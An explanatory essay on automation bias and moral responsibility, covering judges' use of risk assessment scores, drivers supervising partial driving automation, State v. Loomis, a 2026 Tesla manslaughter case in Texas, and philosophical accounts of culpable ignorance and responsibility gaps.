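# Over-reliance on automated decisions by judges and drivers, and responsibility for AI outputs that no one understands

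## Automation bias, opacity and the conditions of moral responsibility

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, despite available evidence to the contrary. Psychologists documented it in airline cockpits in the early 1990s, and researchers have since found it in radiology, drug prescribing and air defence. It now matters in criminal courts and on the roads. Judges, above all in the United States, consult risk assessment instruments, which score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Some judges also work from drafts written by a language model. Drivers supervise partial driving automation (Level 2), in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to act.

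A judge or driver who uses an automated system makes the final decision, but can seldom say how the system reached its output. Sometimes the human follows an output that is wrong, and someone is harmed. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who is then responsible, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

### Following the machine

The best-known demonstration of automation bias is a NASA flight simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which compared airline crews using paper and electronic checklists to shut down an engine during a simulated fire. The electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, although the cockpit instruments indicated otherwise. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed this advice,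 while 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same mistake.

Those percentages come from very few people. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulation with twelve aircrews and three kinds of checklist: paper, electronic with items the crew had to acknowledge by hand, and electronic with no acknowledgement needed. If four crews used each kind, 75% and 25% would be three crews and one. The engine fire is therefore good evidence that trained professionals can make this mistake, but poor evidence of how often they do. The checklist also contained nothing anyone today would call AI.

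A commission error is acting on a wrong automated cue, such as shutting down the wrong engine on faulty advice. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no cue. For example, a pilot using autopilot might let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm sounds, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a fatal case of automation bias outside the simulator. In the Iraq War of 2003, American Patriot missile crews acted on the system's threat classifications although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

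In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a larger group. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events that required a button press. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid did not announce six of the events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments. The aided students followed it on an average of 3.92 of these, and only one student never followed it.

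Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid made people less accurate when it failed and more accurate the rest of the time. This is typical of automation, and it complicates blame, because a person who relied on the machine when it failed often had good reason to want its help.

One explanation for over-reliance on automation is that people are saving mental effort. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, include this in their definition, which attributes the errors to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, users follow the cue because it is available and usually right, and checking it takes effort, not because they have any special reverence for machines. The other explanation is excessive trust. Users think the system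 is more reliable than it is, perhaps because of its reputation or because it has performed well so far.

A simple version of the trust account does not easily explain the behaviour of Skitka's students. They guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed it anyway. Other evidence favours trust, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an experiment that supports both accounts. Among 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. The explanations may fit different situations. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in one set of experiments, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance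 when the contrary data were easy to see. Skitka's group thought that effort and attention mattered more when the data were hard to get.

### Weak and strong forms

The choice of explanation matters for ethics because failing to check the evidence is a different failure from checking it and still deferring to the automated cue. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore divide automation bias into a weak form, in which the user follows the cue without checking the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the user follows it despite being aware of that evidence.

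Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by a third and commission errors by about two thirds compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Their example of strong bias comes from pathology, where experts abandoned their own correct judgments to follow wrong advice from an AI.

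The pathology experiment shows why one might ask whether the strong form exists or is just sensible deference by people who are unsure of themselves. Twenty-eight trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases they dropped their own estimate for a contradictory one from the AI, which improved the answer 29 times and spoiled a correct one 38 times. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in the same field, treats a correct human judgment overturned by wrong advice as a clean sign of automation bias, because this measure excludes cases where the human would have erred anyway.

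It is clean, but it judges a decision by its outcome. Someone who defers to a better judge will sometimes be misled, and chance could produce the gap between 38 and 29. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, whatever the user's self-confidence. That seems right, though it means one has to know how good the system is before calling anyone biased. The results of a trust game they cite are harder to explain away. Among players who had independently judged that a partner was very likely to defect, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when given AI-labelled advice to do so. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

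Going along with a machine is automation bias only if the contrary evidence was within the user's reach. Jovchevski and colleagues take this to mean that a person with the expertise of the role could have recognised the evidence with proper effort. If an analyst has a few seconds per case and no means of checking, the problem is overwork or the employer's misuse of the tool, not automation bias. Incentives can also lead people to rely on tools they don't trust. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk tools predict behaviour reliably, but preferred to use them because a score lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision.

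The opposite failing is algorithm aversion. People who have seen a system err may discount or reject its advice afterwards, even when it outperforms them. They may then override the system, meaning that they depart from its recommendation, when following it would have been better. A judge can jail the wrong person by ignoring a low risk score or by trusting a high one.

It is uncertain how much of the laboratory evidence applies to courts and roads. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine that found it used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. This is mildly reassuring about judges. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares military cadets with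 the general public, cites an earlier review that seems more relevant to drivers. In that review, people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a car that hardly ever fails may be the hardest kind to supervise.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot find out or understand how it got from input to output. Opacity is distinct from automation bias. A pilot can follow a bad checklist while knowing how checklists work, and a patient can take a doctor's advice without bias even when unable to reconstruct the doctor's reasoning. But opacity makes the bias harder to resist, because a user who cannot inspect the reasoning can only check the result against other evidence, if there is any.

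Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. The statistician who fitted a formula may understand it when a judge with ten minutes for a hearing does not. Sometimes the obstacle is trade secrecy, because the company knows how its product works but will not publish it. Sometimes the documentation is public but the user lacks the training to understand it. And sometimes the system is so complex that its own developers cannot follow it.

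*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes that most of the instruments courts now use rest on old-fashioned statistics, not the inscrutable AI that people often picture. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, combines nine factors, and its designers appear to have rounded the weights to whole numbers for easy scoring. A judge who cannot explain that score lacks training or time. COMPAS, the subject of most public argument, is hard to explain because it is a commercial product and its vendor, Equivant, provides limited documentation. The undisclosed method may be simple, since researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working system based on advanced machine learning. It belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board and combines the results of many decision trees.

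Driving systems and language models both rely on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of parameters set through training rather than by engineers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose AI cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that much of what developers do know is proprietary. A judge using an AI-written draft therefore faces both complexity and secrecy, and probably lacks technical training as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that the average military officer may not know enough about AI to understand its risks at a technical level. The same is probably true of the average judge or motorist.

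The interface can make an automated system more opaque. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, observed that pilots often see a display that looks simple but hides a very complicated set of functions and couplings. The small dashboard icon that lights up when a car is steering itself similarly hides much of the system's complexity from the driver.

The source of the opacity affects who could have reduced it. A company chooses to keep a formula secret, and a legislature or a court could refuse to buy the tool on those terms. If judges don't understand how a tool works, courts can train them. But if no one has a full explanation of a large network's output, no one can disclose or teach it.

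### What it takes to be responsible

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding a person responsible. Both go back to Aristotle, who excused what people do under force or through ignorance. The control condition requires that the person be able to influence what happens, which a driver whose brakes fail without warning cannot do. The epistemic condition requires that the person know the relevant facts, or be able and obliged to know them. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial does not meet this condition.

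The words "able and obliged to know" carry a lot of weight. Ignorance excuses only when it is innocent, and a nurse who never reads labels cannot plead not having known what the label said. Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak automation bias in this way. The user who could have looked, and whose role required looking, ought to have known better, and is negligent. (They think that strong bias involves a different wrong, a surrender of judgment that the role does not permit.)

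Whether a person had control also depends on which moment one examines. A driver may be able to do nothing half a second before a collision, but the same driver chose to switch the system on and chose where to look during the minute before.

Even when both conditions hold, "responsible" can mean several things. Blameworthiness is deserving blame for an act or its outcome. Answerability is owing others an account of one's conduct, whether or not one deserves blame. A surgeon whose patient dies despite faultless care owes the family an explanation but does not deserve blame. Legal liability concerns what the law can make someone pay or suffer. A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, while American judges are generally immune from damages suits over their rulings, however badly they reasoned.

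A responsibility gap exists when it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Nobody might be to blame for a harm even though several people still have a duty to explain it and an insurer still pays. Anyone who reports a gap should therefore say which kind of responsibility is missing.

### The judge case and the driver case

Two invented examples give the competing views something definite to disagree about.

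In the judge case, a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The court's risk assessment instrument returns a high score. Its vendor keeps the weights secret, so neither the judge nor the defence lawyer can trace how the instrument produced the score. The score is wrong because it counts two missed court dates that belong to another person of the same name. The court file on the judge's desk has the correct record. The judge relies on the score and detains the defendant, who would have attended every hearing. The defendant spends four months in jail and loses a job.

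A risk score estimates a probability, so one defendant who behaves well does not prove it wrong. The instruments are also only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (This is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend or abscond had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not.) Even when they work as designed, tools with this level of accuracy will give high scores to many people who would have caused no trouble. In the judge case, however, the score rests on a mistake of fact, and the information needed to correct it was available in the room.

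In the driver case, a driver is going home on a motorway using a Level 2 system in hands-free mode, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. The system has handled the same route for months without trouble. A broken-down car is stopped in the lane ahead, in plain view for about six seconds. The system fails to detect it, does not brake and sounds no alarm. The driver does not brake either, and the crash kills the person in the stopped car. The manufacturer's engineers can later reproduce the failure but cannot explain why the network missed this car after detecting thousands like it.

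The judge makes a commission error and the driver an omission error. Either error could reflect weak or strong bias, depending on the details. The judge may never have opened the file, or may have read it, seen the discrepancy, and assumed that the instrument must be using more information. The driver may have been looking at the scenery, or may have seen the stopped car and waited for the system to deal with it.

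The cases differ in other ways. The judge had time to think and a professional duty to give reasons, while the driver had six seconds and no training. The driver chose to switch the system on, but the judge did not choose the instrument. The workings of the score were secret, but someone at the vendor could have explained it, whereas no one could have explained the car's failure.

### Four answers and what divides them

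Four views compete over who is morally responsible in such cases.

- The judge and the driver remain fully responsible. The decision was theirs, and so were the duties that came with it.
- Opacity can leave no one responsible. The user could not have known enough, and the makers could not have foreseen or controlled this particular output.
- Responsibility moves to the makers of the system and to the institutions that bought it, approved it or told people to use it.
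- Many people are responsible at once, and one person's share does not cancel another's.

The epistemic condition for moral responsibility requires knowledge of the relevant facts, but it is disputed whether those include how a system works or only how often, and in what circumstances, it goes wrong. If a judge must understand an instrument to use it properly, using one whose workings are secret might be a fault in itself. A driver with months of uneventful trips had some grounds for confidence if a track record is enough, and the remaining question is what else the driver should have known.

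Other disagreements depend on facts, such as whether judges defer to scores or mostly rely on their own judgment, and whether an ordinary person can keep monitoring a car that almost never needs it. If hardly anyone can, the driver's control may be only nominal. It also matters whether explanations, warnings and other safeguards reduce over-reliance, because a maker who left out an effective safeguard is harder to excuse than one who had none available. Another factual question is whom people blame when a machine contributed to the harm. It is harder to say whether their reactions are evidence of what anyone deserves.

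## The view that the judge or driver stays fully responsible

On this view, the judge and the driver are as responsible for the harm as they would have been without the machine. The judge chose detention but had the authority to release the defendant, and the driver could see the stopped car clearly and could have braked. The view allows that other people may also be responsible.

People who hold this view think that opacity makes the user's position worse. The judge knew that the formula was secret, the driver knew that they had no idea how the car recognised obstacles, and both relied on the machine anyway. The AI consultant Alexandra Frye makes this argument about companies in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA. Frye borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which is what we know we don't know, and opaque ignorance, which is what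 we can't yet imagine. Companies know that many AI models can't reliably explain particular decisions, that these models struggle in situations unlike their training data, and that automation changes how people behave. Frye argues that companies therefore can't plead ignorance when one of these problems causes harm.

The argument only partly applies to judges and drivers. A company can test a model before using it and monitor the results, but a judge can't test a secret formula. Still, a judge can compare the score with the court file and a driver can watch the road without understanding the machine. The view is therefore strongest when the error is visible from outside the system, as it was in both cases.

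### When ignorance is someone's own fault

The obvious defence is ignorance. The judge didn't know that the score counted another person's missed court dates, and the driver, if looking at the scenery, didn't know that a car had stopped ahead. Ignorance normally excuses people unless they are to blame for it, and philosophers disagree about when they are. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy criticises one prominent answer and defends a rival. Rudy counts forgetting as ignorance, because what matters is whether the person was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the action wrong.

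An example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen helps separate the two answers. A surgeon orders type B blood for a patient whose blood is type A. The chart has the correct type, and standard practice is to double-check it just before surgery, but the surgeon neglects to.

On the tracing account, which Rosen and Michael Zimmerman defend, blame for acting in ignorance has to go back to an earlier, knowing failure to find out. The argument runs as follows:

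1. The surgeon is to blame for the transfusion only if the surgeon is to blame for not knowing the blood type.
2. People are directly to blame only for what they directly control.
3. Nobody directly controls their own ignorance, because noticing and remembering are not things one does on purpose.
4. People do control it indirectly, by taking precautions. So the surgeon is to blame for not knowing the blood type only if the surgeon is to blame for not checking the chart.
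5. But people usually skip precautions without realising it. If the surgeon forgot about the chart, that is another piece of ignorance, and the same reasoning applies to it.

Perhaps the surgeon is forgetful and should have asked a colleague for a reminder. Then the question is whether the surgeon knowingly failed to ask. The surgeon is to blame only if, at some earlier point, they knew that a precaution was required, expected to remain ignorant without it, and skipped it anyway. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", meaning an act against one's own judgment of what one ought to do.

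Rudy rejects the idea of control behind this argument. On the capacity account, the surgeon is to blame if they should have been aware of the need to check and could have been. "Could" means that the surgeon had the relevant abilities, such as remembering, noticing what matters and acting on it, and a fair opportunity to use them, so that nothing in the situation made this excessively difficult. Someone who had both had the control that blame requires, even if they never exercised it. The search for a blameworthy failure can therefore stop at the surgeon's failure to check the chart.

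Because it may seem impossible to show that someone could have remembered what they forgot, Rudy presumes that apparently normal adults had the ability and the opportunity to remember, unless there is evidence against it. Such evidence would include a neurological disease that damages memory, a record of nearly always forgetting in similar situations, or a third consecutive 12-hour shift in an underfunded hospital.

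Rudy also thinks that people who do wrong in culpable ignorance are less blameworthy than people who do the same thing knowingly. A judge who overlooked the court file can therefore deserve blame, but less than a judge who knew the score was wrong.

### What the two accounts imply for the judge and the driver

Suppose the judge never opened the court file. If the judge believed that a judge ought to look but decided to save ten minutes, the judge is to blame under both the tracing account and the capacity account. If it never occurred to the judge to look, the judge has an excuse under the tracing account, unless there was some earlier knowing lapse, such as skipping a training session on the instrument's errors while believing that judges had a duty to attend. Under the capacity account, the judge is to blame even without an earlier lapse, because the judge was able to read the file, had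 time to read it, and was required to by the job.

A judge might read the file, see the discrepancy, and assume that the instrument was using more information. On the tracing account, if the judge believed that deferring to an officially approved instrument was proper, there was no akratic act (an act against one's own better judgment), and the judge has an excuse. This is odd, because this judge had better evidence of the mistake than a judge who never looked, and could have resolved the discrepancy by asking the lawyers one question. On the capacity account, the judge is to blame for not asking.

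The driver who saw the stopped car and waited for the system to brake is in a similar position but has much less time. Drivers know that they must be ready to act, so a driver who keeps waiting as the gap closes may well be acting against their own judgment. The two accounts will often lead to the same conclusion about this driver.

The tracing and capacity accounts disagree more sharply about the driver who was looking at the scenery. Attention usually drifts without any decision to let it drift, so a tracing theorist has to look for an earlier decision. On the tracing view, the driver is to blame if they had often caught themselves daydreaming in hands-free mode, believed it was wrong to use it in that state, and switched it on anyway, but not if they had never noticed the problem. On the capacity account, someone with normal eyesight could have seen a car that was in plain view for six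 seconds, but it is unclear whether the driver still had a fair opportunity to keep watching after months of trouble-free automation. There is no comparable doubt about the judge who never opened the file, so the capacity account supports blaming the judge more firmly than it supports blaming the driver.

### Weak automation bias as negligence

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take. It does not require intent to harm or awareness of the danger. Weak automation bias, which means following a cue without checking it, fits this description closely. The judge has a duty to the defendant to check the file but skips it without thinking about the risk, and the defendant suffers a harm that checking would have prevented. The surgeon makes the same mistake without any automation. Reliance counts as automation bias only when the contrary evidence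 was available to the user, so any case of it already meets much of the test for negligence.

A judge who uses a risk score is negligent if they skip an easy check when someone's liberty is at stake. Using the score is not itself negligent. Skitka's students did better overall with a fallible aid than without one, and a judge might do better with a risk score. Checking takes more effort for a driver, who would have to do it continuously, so it is harder to say how much checking is reasonable.

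Criminal law distinguishes reckless people, who are aware of a serious risk and disregard it, from negligent people, who should be aware of it but aren't. Tracing theorists look for something close to recklessness. They must therefore think that many people the law holds liable for negligence are morally blameless, although there may be other reasons to hold them liable, such as compensating victims. Capacity theorists can accept that negligent people often deserve blame.

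### *State v. Loomis*

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's ruling and the best-known on a secret risk score, leaves both the decision and the duty of care with the judge. Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences, saying he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent, two of the lesser charges. The prosecutors dropped the other charges under the plea agreement, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

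The COMPAS assessment in the pre-sentence report rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The same report included a warning that risk scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, also warned against using it for sentencing, according to *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020).

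The judge nevertheless cited the score in ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. The judge said that together these suggested Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences totaled eleven years out of a possible seventeen and a half, with six years in initial confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that the score therefore couldn't be checked, which violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also objected that the score took gender into account and that it was based on data about groups, which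 he said undermined his right to an individualized sentence.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. On secrecy, it noted that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, and could verify and dispute the 21 questions and answers it listed on matters such as previous arrests. On group data, the court said that a score would raise constitutional problems if it determined the sentence, but that it gave the judge more information when used as one factor among several. The court expected judges to use their discretion in deciding how well a score fitted the defendant. On gender, the court found that including it made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

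The court also accepted that the score carried little or no weight. The sentencing judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that Loomis would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

The ruling limits what judges may do. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and should warn the judge that:

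- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
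- the purpose of COMPAS was to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The court in *Loomis* considered whether the sentencing was fair to the defendant, not whether the judge deserved blame. But its solution, written warnings, works only if judges can recognize what they don't understand about a score, give the score less weight accordingly, and justify the sentence with independent reasons. Whether the warnings help judges do this is an empirical question. The sentencing judge's assurance that the score made no difference is weak evidence, because it came after Loomis had challenged the sentence and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

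The court's answer on secrecy also works better for some errors than for others. In the judge case, the mistake is in the information behind the score, and a list of questions and answers could have exposed it. But if the formula gives too much weight to accurate information, neither the judge nor the defendant can tell. Rubel and colleagues think the process wronged Loomis even if it did not lengthen his sentence, because people facing prison should be able to understand how a court evaluates them and use this to make their case. They also warn of agency laundering, in which people distance themselves from morally suspect decisions by attributing the decisions to an algorithm.

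### The driver's duty and the Texas crash of 2026

The rule for drivers is more direct. Under the definition from SAE International, an engineering standards body, Level 2 requires the driver "to be fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Tesla likewise says that its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems require fully attentive drivers. An engineering standard can't settle who deserves blame, but it means drivers can't claim that nobody told them what their job was.

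On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. On 1 July prosecutors charged the driver, Michael Butler, with manslaughter.

Butler told police that he was on a food delivery run in Full Self-Driving mode, changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out", according to the arrest affidavit summarised in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). He denied having felt ill. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), which also draws on court documents, reports that he last remembered being on a highway in self-driving mode.

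The vehicle data support part of this account and contradict another part. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* describes court records in which the system drove without incident in the hours and minutes before the crash. It then signalled left and began to steer left. At that point the accelerator went down, the steering wheel turned right, and the car headed for the house. Within six seconds the pedal was fully down, and the car reached 73 mph. The records show no braking in the final minute.

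Investigators found no mechanical fault. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Butler's phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" (Full Self-Driving). According to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, prosecutors are using the searches as evidence that he overrode the system's speed on purpose.

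The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, published preliminary findings on 15 July. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and hit the house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The data do not establish why the pedal was pressed. The board had not yet determined the probable cause, and the federal road safety regulator had opened its own investigation.

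It is also unclear how much the system was still doing. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* compares the case with an earlier Tesla crash, in which pressing the accelerator overrode the automatic speed control but not the automatic steering, emergency braking or collision warning. Full Self-Driving may or may not work the same way. Avila's family is suing Tesla and Butler, and its lawyers want to analyse the data themselves. As of July 2026, no court had tested the criminal charge.

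Whether Butler is to blame depends on which explanation of the crash is true. If he lost consciousness without warning, he had no control and is not to blame on either account. If he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal, as Electrek suspects, he may still have been negligent for not paying attention beforehand. If he floored the accelerator on purpose, he was overriding the machine, so the crash has little to do with automation bias.

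Texas law defines manslaughter as recklessly causing a death, which requires awareness of the risk. A lesser offence, criminally negligent homicide, covers people who should have been aware of the risk. The prosecutors chose a charge that requires something like the knowing failure that the tracing theorist describes, which may be why the phone searches matter to them. Marquette Law School mentions only one earlier criminal prosecution of this kind, and it is closer to the driver case. The driver in that prosecution was using Autopilot when the car ran a red light and killed two people.

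### Does tracing excuse almost everyone?

If blame must trace back to a knowing failure, it is much rarer than people suppose, as Rosen accepts. Most people who do wrong think at the time that their action is acceptable overall, so they too act in ignorance, and outsiders are seldom justified in believing otherwise. This leads to scepticism about nearly all blame, so anyone who wants to hold the judge and the driver fully responsible can't rely on the tracing account alone.

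One possible reply is that users of opaque systems are a special case because they know they are ignorant of how the system works. The surgeon forgot about the chart, but a Wisconsin judge who uses COMPAS should have a written notice that the formula is secret. But tracing also requires the judge to believe that they ought to find out more or put the score aside, and a judge who regularly receives scores in official reports may well believe the opposite. The reply therefore applies to some judges and probably few drivers.

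The capacity account offers a better reply, because it denies that ignorance is always beyond direct control. A tracing theorist will object that the surgeon didn't check the chart because of some further ignorance, and that blame for that ignorance also needs explaining. Rudy answers that people can have duties to remember and notice things, as well as duties to act, and that they can be directly to blame for failing to remember or notice if they had the ability and a fair opportunity to do so.

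Rudy admits to having no conclusive argument against the tracing theorist's idea of control, and writes for readers who want to preserve at least some ordinary judgments of blame. A sceptic can fairly reply that wanting to preserve blame is no evidence that anyone deserves it. But the tracing account is awkward too, because it makes complacency an excuse: the less judges think about their duty to check, the less they can be blamed for not checking.

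### Can people do what the duty requires?

Even on the capacity account, nobody deserves blame for failing to do what people cannot do. If long, uneventful stretches of automated driving wear down almost everyone's attention, the driver may have had no fair opportunity to notice the stopped car. A judge with forty hearings in a morning could object on similar grounds.

Defenders of the view can reply that the driver is at fault for an earlier choice. Even if the driver was unable to keep watching, they could have left hands-free mode off or used it for shorter stretches. On this reply, the driver is like someone who sets off on a long drive while exhausted, and who is at fault for setting off whether or not they could later have stayed awake. Rudy makes a similar point about a surgeon who nearly always forgets the chart and may therefore have a duty to ask colleagues for a reminder.

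The comparison holds only if the driver could have known about the danger. Exhausted people usually feel tired, whereas a driver who has had months of trouble-free trips has reason to think all is well. Blaming the driver for the earlier choice also changes what the fault is. Switching on a legal feature on a motorway is a small fault, if it is one at all, and many drivers do it every day without hurting anyone.

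Evidence about human vigilance also casts doubt on Rudy's presumption that normal adults could have done what they failed to do. When this presumption fails, it is usually because of something particular to one person, such as a memory disorder or an exhausting shift. But if most people cannot reliably watch the road while a car drives itself, the presumption fails for drivers in general, and anyone who blames a particular driver needs positive evidence that this driver could have kept watching. This argument does little to excuse a judge, because limits on human attention do not prevent a judge who has the time from reading a file they already have.

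## The view that opacity can leave no one responsible

Suppose the driver could not have kept watching after months of trouble-free trips, and the engineers could not have foreseen that the network would miss this particular car. Then there may be nobody to blame for the death, which would be a responsibility gap.

People can easily mistake other situations for a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that argues against the gap, gives the example of stepping in chewing gum. Somebody dropped it and deserves a reprimand, but you will never find out who. The chapter also discusses the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. The crew had left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Responsibility was diffuse, meaning that several people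 shared it and it was difficult to work out how much each of them bore. Responsibility can also shift, for instance from the driver to a manufacturer that sold a car it knew to be unsafe.

A responsibility gap exists only if everyone has a valid excuse at the same time. Opponents can therefore refute the claim of a gap by finding one responsible person, while defenders have to excuse the driver, the engineers, their managers and the regulator.

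### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) named the responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap*, which begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by explaining in a manual how the machine will behave. If you burn your house down with a normal candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, is not to blame if the rover falls into a hole.

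Matthias then imagines a rover that learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, along with estimates of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to choose its route. It too falls into a hole. No operator steered it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. One can set out the general argument as follows:

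1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do in light of them. (This premise contains both the epistemic condition and the control condition. Matthias treats knowledge as part of control.)
2. The designers of a neural network do not write its behaviour line by line and cannot look up what it has learned. They can only test it and observe the results. (Epistemic condition.)
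3. A system that keeps learning in use adapts to its surroundings by trial and error, so its designers cannot remove all its mistakes beforehand. (Mainly the control condition.)
4. Operators often cannot supervise such a system, either because it has information they lack (epistemic condition) or because it works too fast for them (control condition).
5. So for some harms nobody has enough knowledge and control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

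Matthias adds a practical claim that uses neither condition: we will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

An obvious objection is that engineers do know roughly how often their systems fail. Matthias answers in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best possible performance, nobody can predict from that what a particular lift will do. This is true but a weak answer, because we blame people who skid on bald tyres even though they didn't know which bend would cause the skid.

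The argument does not fit the judge case well. The vendor chose the weights in the formula and could look them up, so premises 2 and 3 do not apply. The argument fits the driver case better, because the engineers could not explain why the network missed the car. But premise 4 is doubtful there, since the stopped car was in plain view and the driver had better information than the system. Matthias's argument supports a responsibility gap in the driver case only if months of uneventful automation had made it practically impossible for the driver to keep watching.

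### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

Matthias thought that having an expert check every output would defeat the purpose of the machine. Courts and many employers nevertheless keep a person in the loop, meaning that the system makes a recommendation and a human decides. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, agree that this is often necessary but argue that it is not enough. They use "responsibility" to mean deserving praise or blame.

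They first explain that a person is needed because, if a system rejects job applicants by itself, nobody made the decision. The people who built or bought the system can at most be indirectly responsible, through some earlier fault such as careless testing, and often there was no such fault. A well-tested system can still go wrong when a case has an unusual combination of features, and even the best possible hiring system might treat a few applicants unfairly.

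The person who makes the final decision must meet the epistemic condition, which Baum and colleagues say requires being "in a position to know the action under relevant descriptions". Suppose you switch on a light and, through a freak fault in the wiring, electrocute your neighbour. You knew you were switching on a light but could not have known you were electrocuting anyone, so you are not directly responsible for the electrocution.

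Baum and colleagues' main example is Herbert, a human resources manager. A hiring system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, and Herbert follows the recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. His ignorance is innocent, so he is not indirectly responsible. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. They conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination.

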